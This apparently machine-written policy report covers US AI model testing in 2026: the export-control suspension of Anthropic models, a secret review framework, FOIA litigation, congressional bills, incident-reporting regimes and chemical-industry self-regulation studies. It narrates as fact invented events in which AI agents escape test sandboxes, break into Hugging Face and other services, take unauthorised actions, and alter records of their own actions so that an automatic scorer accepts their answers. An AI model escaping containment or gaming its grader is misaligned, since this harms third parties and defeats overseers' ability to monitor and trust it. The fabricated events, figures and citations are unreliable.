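The final clause on testing states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, and agencies keep their existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. The order gives companies no right to enforce its terms in court. It also does not specify what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

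### The interventions of June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the company ninety minutes to comply. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit, the bureau relied on an export-control power it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model.

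The directive led to the suspension of Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, worldwide, including for Americans, although the Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Suspending the models for everyone may have been the only practical way to comply, since a company can hardly check every user's nationality in an hour and a half.

Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for trusted partners that government agencies had designated but did not name publicly. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July.

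OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. It gave the model only to a small group of partners, writing that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner quotes these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

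### The unpublished framework

Officials had not yet finished the framework when they intervened in June. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said it had been "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, representatives of several large technology companies travelled to Washington to review the framework, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. The official said the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

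Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who heard about the White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises the press reports. According to these reports, a covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Threats to national security could include far more than hacking, so the framework may go beyond the order it is based on.

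Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use. Restricting employees' use could hurt a developer more than the delay in release, because developers increasingly use their best models to do research on the next ones.

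Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers a burden but leaves a gap in the protection. A company can withdraw a closed model, as the June suspension showed, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An attacker who cannot get a closed model early could wait for an open one with similar abilities. The review would still have given defenders some time, which would help only if they used it.

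Most open-source developers also missed the August preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the text. Large companies that have read it can prepare for a review while they are still training a model. A start-up with a closed model may not learn what officials expect until they contact it.

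The White House has been similarly secretive about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order called for and that began on 14 July. Companies and agencies use it to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal basis. GOLD EAGLE appears to rely on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued, those protections were due to lapse on 30 September, and a senior official had said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

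### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. No agency had produced a record by the end of August, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

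It asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up the process. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so on an ordinary schedule several more models would go through the review before the records arrived. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government replied by letter that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter.

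| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, and legal privileges |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Legal privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

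Even without the documents, the index shows the dates of messages about trusted partners. The first is from the day before OpenAI's limited launch, five weeks before the date on the framework. The last is from mid-September, so the government was still clearing partners long after the June interventions, and early access had become a regular practice.

The government cites the draft order as its record of the programme's legal authority. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government may therefore have no later document explaining which law it relies on, or its search may have missed one.

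The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The exemption covers only properly classified records, so either the official was wrong or the government classified some or all of the framework later. A judge could settle this by reading the seven pages in private and ordering the release of anything the exemptions do not protect. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

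### Whether this is licensing

Critics on both the left and the right think the government is now licensing AI models without a law that allows it. Conner made this argument for the Center for American Progress and again in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), for the legal publication Lawfare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted earlier, on 26 June, takes a similar view and describes the order as establishing a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

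Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that the steps together do, because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it to everyone. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but only two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. Conner's argument does not depend on Anthropic having refused a request, since OpenAI only had to know that the government could do the same to its products in ninety minutes.

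A more reassuring legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, that the order does not invoke one, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. But courts may be less useful against short, informal restrictions. The controls on Anthropic ended after 18 days, before most lawsuits would get far, and OpenAI had agreed to its delay, which would have made the delay hard to challenge.

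The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* offers another interpretation of the order. It argues that the licensing clause rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but that the benchmark gives a future Congress something any mandatory system would need. This is a fair reading of the order's text, though Conner's account better fits what the government did in June.

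The lack of public rules also makes abuse harder to detect. Conner describes two hypothetical cases: a government gives one political party's national committee early access to a model and refuses the other, or it delays one company's model while approving a competitor's. He gives no evidence that either has happened. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the company's supporters had reason to ask whether security was the only motive for the export controls. Published criteria would help the government answer that question.

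Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in June that the government had not hired the experts it needed and had created an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals, PYMNTS reported. Officials finished the framework after he spoke, and it may have made decisions more consistent, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

### The case for secrecy and early access

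Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and so avoid review, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because attackers could use a list of the banks and utilities with early access to work out which ones lack it. The government also says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

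These arguments are a stronger objection to Protect Democracy's demand for partners' names than to its demand for the framework's rules. A hacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, which office conducts it or how a company can contest the result. The seven-page framework may also describe how companies must protect a model during the review. Those details could help a thief, but officials could black them out. The legal basis should be even easier to disclose.

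Secrecy can also weaken security. Protect Democracy notes that independent researchers cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. If researchers knew that the review covered only hacking ability, for example, they could focus on testing whether a model stays within its test environment.

The government could publish the procedure and still give hospitals early access. The main objection to early access is that it delays release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The size of these effects depends on how often the government uses the full review period. A company that released a covered model every 60 days, with a 30-day review each time, would have a model under review half the time. It could keep the same schedule by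 finishing each model a month earlier, but its customers would always be using older technology.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, says he favours cooperation with industry over regulation. He said on 1 October that once a government gets directly involved, it tends "to want to adjust the dials directly", and that this is difficult to reverse (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Less than four months earlier, the Commerce Department had taken two models off the market, so the absence of regulation had not prevented direct intervention. A law could limit such interventions by stating when the government may use them and for how long.

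### What testing has found and changed

Cairncross also said that CAISSI and others were evaluating models with industry, and that this work included safeguards and secure test environments. Starks reports no results from these tests. In the letter and index of 30 October, the government did not disclose which models the framework covers or which companies take part. It is also not publicly known whether a review under the framework has led a developer to fix a model, add a safeguard or cancel a release.

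The clearest effects so far are on release dates. Anthropic's models were off the general market for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and its clearance. The White House commitments and the NIST framework produced no change in conduct as easy to observe. But both delays came before the government had finished its 2026 framework, and one resulted from an export-control order. The delays are evidence that companies respond to government pressure, but not much evidence of how well the framework works.

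It is also unclear whether the delays made anyone safer. The trusted partners might have used the extra days to repair thousands of flaws, or they might still have been learning to use the model. The government could find out by asking each partner how many serious flaws it found during early access and how many it repaired before public release. It could publish the totals without naming partners or describing flaws. It could also report how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many led to changes.

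Responsibility for such a report may be hard to assign. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that the force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the June order had made one of the leaders of the testing framework.

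### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to give frontier AI testing a legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Evaluation | Power over releases | Other main features |
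| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A federal system under the new regulator | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A federal system under the new regulator | An advanced model would need approval before release | |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block a dangerous model | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for some harm to third parties |

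The difference between a power to block and a duty to get approval matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies finish 15 advanced models in a year and the regulator has time to evaluate 10. If the regulator only had the power to block models, the other five could go on sale without an evaluation. If every model needed approval, those five would have to wait, and their developers would complain about the delay. The MONITOR Act, which requires approval, therefore protects the public better when the regulator is slow, but it also gives the regulator more power over companies.

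The FRONTIER Act would impose less on developers. But without binding safety standards, a company might not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block its model. That uncertainty is one of the main complaints about the current system. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by explaining each decision, so that later developers knew what to expect.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they could see problems months before release. They could also examine models that a company only uses internally, which a review at the point of sale would miss. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access, but Anthropic chose METR and can redact parts of its reports. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give companies a financial reason to contain their agents during tests, even if they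 never planned to sell the model.

Any of the three would be more open than the present framework in one respect, because Congress publishes the laws it passes. Evaluation results could still be kept secret. The EU's AI Office, for example, enforces published rules but receives far more information about models than the public does. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model only with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A company could then challenge a decision like the one in June, and outsiders could read the government's reasons.

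Any of the bills would need the signature of Trump, who has rejected calls for AI regulation, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if it became law in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Until Congress acts, the June order and the unpublished framework remain in place.

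## Reporting of incidents and harms after release

The federal review, like most company frameworks, concentrates on what a developer can learn before it releases a model. Some harms are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations. A team that tests 30,000 conversations has a chance of about

30,000/1,000,000 = 3%

of seeing even one case. If the public then has 50 million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 50 of them will go wrong every day.

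Larger tests would not solve the whole problem, because users connect models to tools that the testers never tried, and people change their habits, like the underwriters who gradually stopped reading the files. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 adds that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence. Tests can also cause harm. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, so monitoring has to begin before release.

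### What a reporting system needs

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot doubles a child's dose and the child spends a night in hospital. The hospital doesn't know that a chatbot was involved, the pharmacy doesn't know that the child was hospitalized, and the company that built the model doesn't know either of these things.

To handle a case in which a pharmacy's chatbot harms a child, a reporting system needs a definition of an incident that a busy pharmacist can apply. It also has to give somebody the duty to report. If only the developer has that duty, it may never hear about the harm. A deadline stops a company from waiting until it has investigated everything, and a short first report followed by a fuller one is usually enough. Whoever receives the report needs the staff to investigate and the power to get the chatbot fixed. Other pharmacies that use the same model then need to hear about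 the fault, without learning the child's name.

The reporting system is more useful if it also covers near misses. A pharmacist who notices the wrong dose in time has found the same fault that a hospital admission would have revealed, and near misses will be much more common than admissions.

### The intrusions of 2026

The agents that OpenAI was testing began their main attack on Hugging Face on 8 July and were most active from 11 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It announced the breach on 16 July and wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had informed law enforcement.

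OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

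A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving dates, that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

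Anthropic found its own cases after OpenAI's public disclosure prompted it to look. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, though it could not reach one of them at first, and published its findings on 30 July. In August it found the fourth case, from January, and it has since notified everyone affected.

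| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the intrusions | 8 July (main attack on Hugging Face) | January for the earliest case, April for the earliest of the first three |
| Company learned of them | 20 July | 24 July, and August for the January case |
| Contact with those affected | Hugging Face by 21 July, owners of other accounts afterwards | From 27 July |
| Contact with authorities | Law enforcement and others, on undisclosed dates | None mentioned in its July statement |
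| First public statement | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies published quickly once they knew about the incidents, but there were long delays before they knew. Anthropic took about three months to notice the April intrusion and about seven to notice the January one. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack, and it had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. It later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten these delays, and a company that rarely checks its records will find few incidents to report.

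Victims cannot be relied on to fill the gap in reporting. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers steal certain personal data from them, but the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta also disclosed an intrusion. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, and had written in July that it knew of nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. That may have been true, but under voluntary disclosure the company decides which cases are serious enough to mention.

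### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the tests involved, locked away the experimental model that had led the attack, and rebuilt its testing environment. It now monitors its agents' reasoning and use of tools more closely. Anthropic told California legislators on 10 August that it was limiting its cybersecurity tests to those without open internet access until better monitoring was in place. The dates make the cause of these changes in company practice unusually clear.

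OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's own both came out on 26 August. Mission Local reports that the study covered only 26 June to 13 July and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The study period ended six days before the internal alert. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of what it knew and when.

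Most encouragingly, one company's disclosure led another to search its records within two days. Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI says it has shared what it learned about safe testing with the US and UK government institutes. The White House finished its framework for testing models ten days after OpenAI's first statement, but the text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the incident influenced it.

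### Why California received no report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

The Act covers four kinds of incident: theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

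At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" and that companies had disclosed the summer's incidents voluntarily (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

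For the first three kinds of incident this is clearly right, because nobody was hurt and nobody has put the damage near the Act's $1 billion threshold. The rule on deception is less clear. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. But the test was meant to measure hacking, and METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had also altered records of their own actions so that the automatic scorer would accept their answers. The state could argue that the test wasn't designed to elicit that. It would still have to show that the deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring and that it pointed to a higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave the office's view 16 days before the METR report came out.

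Another gap in the Act is that only developers have to report incidents, although anyone may do so voluntarily. A testing company may learn of an intrusion first and have no duty to tell the state. Anthropic's first three cases happened in a testing partner's environment, and the UK institute found one in its own test.

Other companies might learn little even from a reportable incident. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not give the cause or the fix. The state can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, but the public cannot get them through records requests.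 If OpenAI had told only the emergency office, Anthropic might never have begun its search.

The office has opened a secure portal for reports and briefed developers on their duties. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether any reports had arrived, Snow gave no number. The first count may come in 2027, when the office must start publishing a yearly summary without company names. Singer and colleagues expect incidents like those of the summer to become more frequent and want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious ones.

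### The European and international routes

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

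The code of practice sets reporting deadlines that run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement in an incident. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

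OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. If the July intrusions counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its findings. Whether they counted depends partly on the dispute over internal testing. A company could also argue that the code goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches separately. The Commission has said that OpenAI failed to report one earlier incident, so a broad definition and a short deadline don't guarantee that companies will report.

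The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to make reports comparable across borders. In February 2025 it published a common reporting template with 29 criteria, including what happened, how severe the harm was and who suffered it. Seven of the criteria are mandatory for anyone who uses the template. The OECD also separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The irregular activity OpenAI saw in May might have counted as a hazard, and a regulator that collected reports of hazards could have asked about it two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

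But no company has to fill in the template, and the OECD has no power to act on the answers. To make it binding, governments would have to write it into their own laws. California's law allows for something similar. According to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state's emergency office can accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of its own.

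| Route | What counts | Who has to report, and when | Who receives it | Reports so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | Frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services | No published count |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories with systemic-risk models, within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | No known public count |
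| OECD common framework | Harm from AI, or a plausible risk of it | Nobody | Any authority that adopts the template | None of its own |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm from AI, mostly found in news reports | Nobody | The public | More than 1,000 incidents |

### What counts from the press can show

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which depends on volunteers and editors. The OECD's monitor uses software to pick AI incidents out of the news. Both are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong. A hospital planning to buy a diagnostic tool, for example, can look up how similar tools have failed.

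Neither can show how often harm occurs. An incident reaches the press only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and tells a journalist who thinks it worth a story. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in one year and 2% become news, while 800 happen in the next and 5% become news:

1,000 × 2% = 20

800 × 5% = 40

The database would show incidents doubling in a year when harm fell by a fifth. It can also understate growth in harm once chatbots' mistakes become too ordinary to report.

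The intrusions of 2026 show how reports can lag behind incidents. Snow called them the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties on their own. A count based on news reports at the beginning of July would have been zero, although at least three intrusions had already happened, in January, April and May. A graph of the intrusions by publication date would show a sudden rise in the summer, mainly because companies had started looking for them.

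It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), treats Anthropic's first three intrusions as a single event, while Anthropic counts three incidents across six test runs. The entry is labelled "AI generated" and dates the intrusions to between April and July, so it leaves out the one from January.

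Anthropic's own search is better evidence of frequency because it records how many runs were checked. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six, or about one in 23,500. Even this rate applies only to one kind of test at one company, and the search missed the January case. There is no rate for other developers. KQED notes that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI or the Chinese developers does not mean they had no incidents.

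Regulators could get better numbers by asking each developer how many runs or conversations it checked, how it chose them and how many incidents it found. A company that reported five incidents after checking everything might then look better than one that reported none after checking very little.

### The G7 reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process code. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code that covers more than individual incidents. Organisations answer questions in seven areas, including how they assess risks and handle incidents and what research on social risks they support, and the OECD publishes the answers.

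The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Many combined technical tests with red-teaming by staff or outsiders. Tools that show whether AI made an image or text were still rare outside the largest technology companies.

The framework puts all the answers in one format, which makes it easier to compare companies in different countries. But participation is voluntary and the OECD does not verify the answers, so they are evidence only of what companies choose to disclose. A company can describe an excellent procedure for handling incidents without revealing whether it has had any.

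### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It does not have to rely on companies' descriptions of themselves, but it can only cover what someone has already studied, and companies are not obliged to provide data for it.

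### A harm without an incident

Many harms do not happen on a specific date, which makes them hard to fit into an incident report. Critics complain that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination (CalMatters, 2025). Lost entry-level jobs are even harder to report as incidents.

Suppose an accounting firm that usually hires ten graduates a year starts using AI to prepare first drafts of accounts and hires only seven. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the firm has dismissed nobody. The three other people it would have hired don't know that they lost out. If 1,000 firms do the same, 3,000 jobs are lost without any incident to report.

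The G7 framework would probably not capture this either. A developer can describe its research on AI and employment, but it does not know how many graduates its customers would otherwise have hired. However, developers can see, at least roughly, which tasks customers hand over completely to the model and which they do together with it. If developers reported those figures every year under the framework, researchers would know which occupations to watch.

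The International AI Safety Report found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. These signs would not have shown up in an average for all workers.

Researchers look for such an effect by comparing groups. If employment among people aged 22 to 25 falls by 10% in occupations where AI can do much of the work and by 3% in other occupations, the difference of 7 percentage points is a better estimate of AI's effect than the full 10%. The estimate is still uncertain, because higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom may have hit the AI-exposed occupations harder. Researchers can check whether older workers in the same occupations lost jobs at the same rate. If they did, the whole occupation may be shrinking. If only young workers lost jobs, AI is a more likely explanation,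 because beginners often do the routine work that it can take over.

If firms cut graduate hiring in the spring, payroll data might show it by the autumn, a study might follow in the winter, and the next annual review could report it a year after the cuts. Statistics agencies could shorten the delay by publishing employment figures by age and occupation every month. Someone would still have to decide what to do about the result. The AI Office can order a company to correct a fault after receiving an incident report, but no AI regulator described here is responsible for responding to a slow fall in graduate hiring.

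## Voluntary safety programmes in the chemical and nuclear industries

Nobody has measured whether a voluntary AI framework such as NIST's reduces harm, but economists have tested a similar programme in the chemical industry. US chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers could compare pollution by members and non-members. Members did no better, and possibly worse. A voluntary programme for US nuclear power plants seems to have worked much better, though its effect is harder to isolate.

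### How Responsible Care began

In 1984, a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care the next year, and the main US trade association adopted it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident caused by one company's carelessness also hurt companies that had been careful.

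The US association required all its members to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes listed what companies should do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

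Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Comparing members with non-members

Simply comparing members with non-members is misleading because companies chose whether to join. The programme will seem to cause pollution if companies with old, dirty plants join because they expect trouble, but if those that join were already planning to clean up, it will seem to have caused improvements they would have made anyway.

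King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level predicted from its size and line of business. In 1990, members were larger and better known than other firms, and polluted more for their size and type.

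King and Lenox first compared how fast members and non-members improved, adjusting for these differences, and found that members improved more slowly. But members may also have differed in ways the data did not capture, so they ran a second test that in effect compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes any difference that stays constant over time, but the estimate relies only on firms that changed status, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160 in six years. The second test found no significant effect. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up members' progress than that it had slowed it.

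The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme probably had little to do with that reduction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Because firms chose whether to join, they looked for influences on that choice that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member firm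 for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. For the full sample, which includes firms with only one plant, the economists used whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began and how common participation was in its line of business.

One study found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so closing that gap would have taken roughly three and a half years.

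This result depends on the assumption that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. Companies also report their own emissions, so if joining made them count more carefully, their reported pollution would rise even if their actual pollution did not. Neither study could fully rule that out. But membership could plausibly make pollution worse. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, which takes pressure off the bad ones.

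### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants per year, a reduction of 69.3%. That implies a rate without the programme of

2.99/0.693 ≈ 4.3

accidents per 100 plants. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, or about 15% of the same rate. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, though both methods found a benefit.

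One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A company that already wants to avoid explosions may only need to learn how, and an industry programme can teach it. If so, voluntary cooperation between AI developers may work better for preventing the theft of model weights, which developers want to avoid anyway, than for reducing harms to outsiders.

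### What certification added

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that the association announced a reform in 2002, partly because laws and regulations by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. From 2005, every member had to have independent auditors examine its headquarters and a sample of its plants, and renew its certificate every three years.

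Researchers tested the reform by comparing changes among members and non-members over the same years. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues found that certification had reduced emissions, but the published version (2019), which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the two studies give little reason to think that the auditors made much difference.

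This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they set no limit on its emissions. The certificate was modelled on ISO's environmental standard and, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covered a company's procedures.

### Inspections by rival operators

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December, the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO works, as it was looking for a model for the oil industry.

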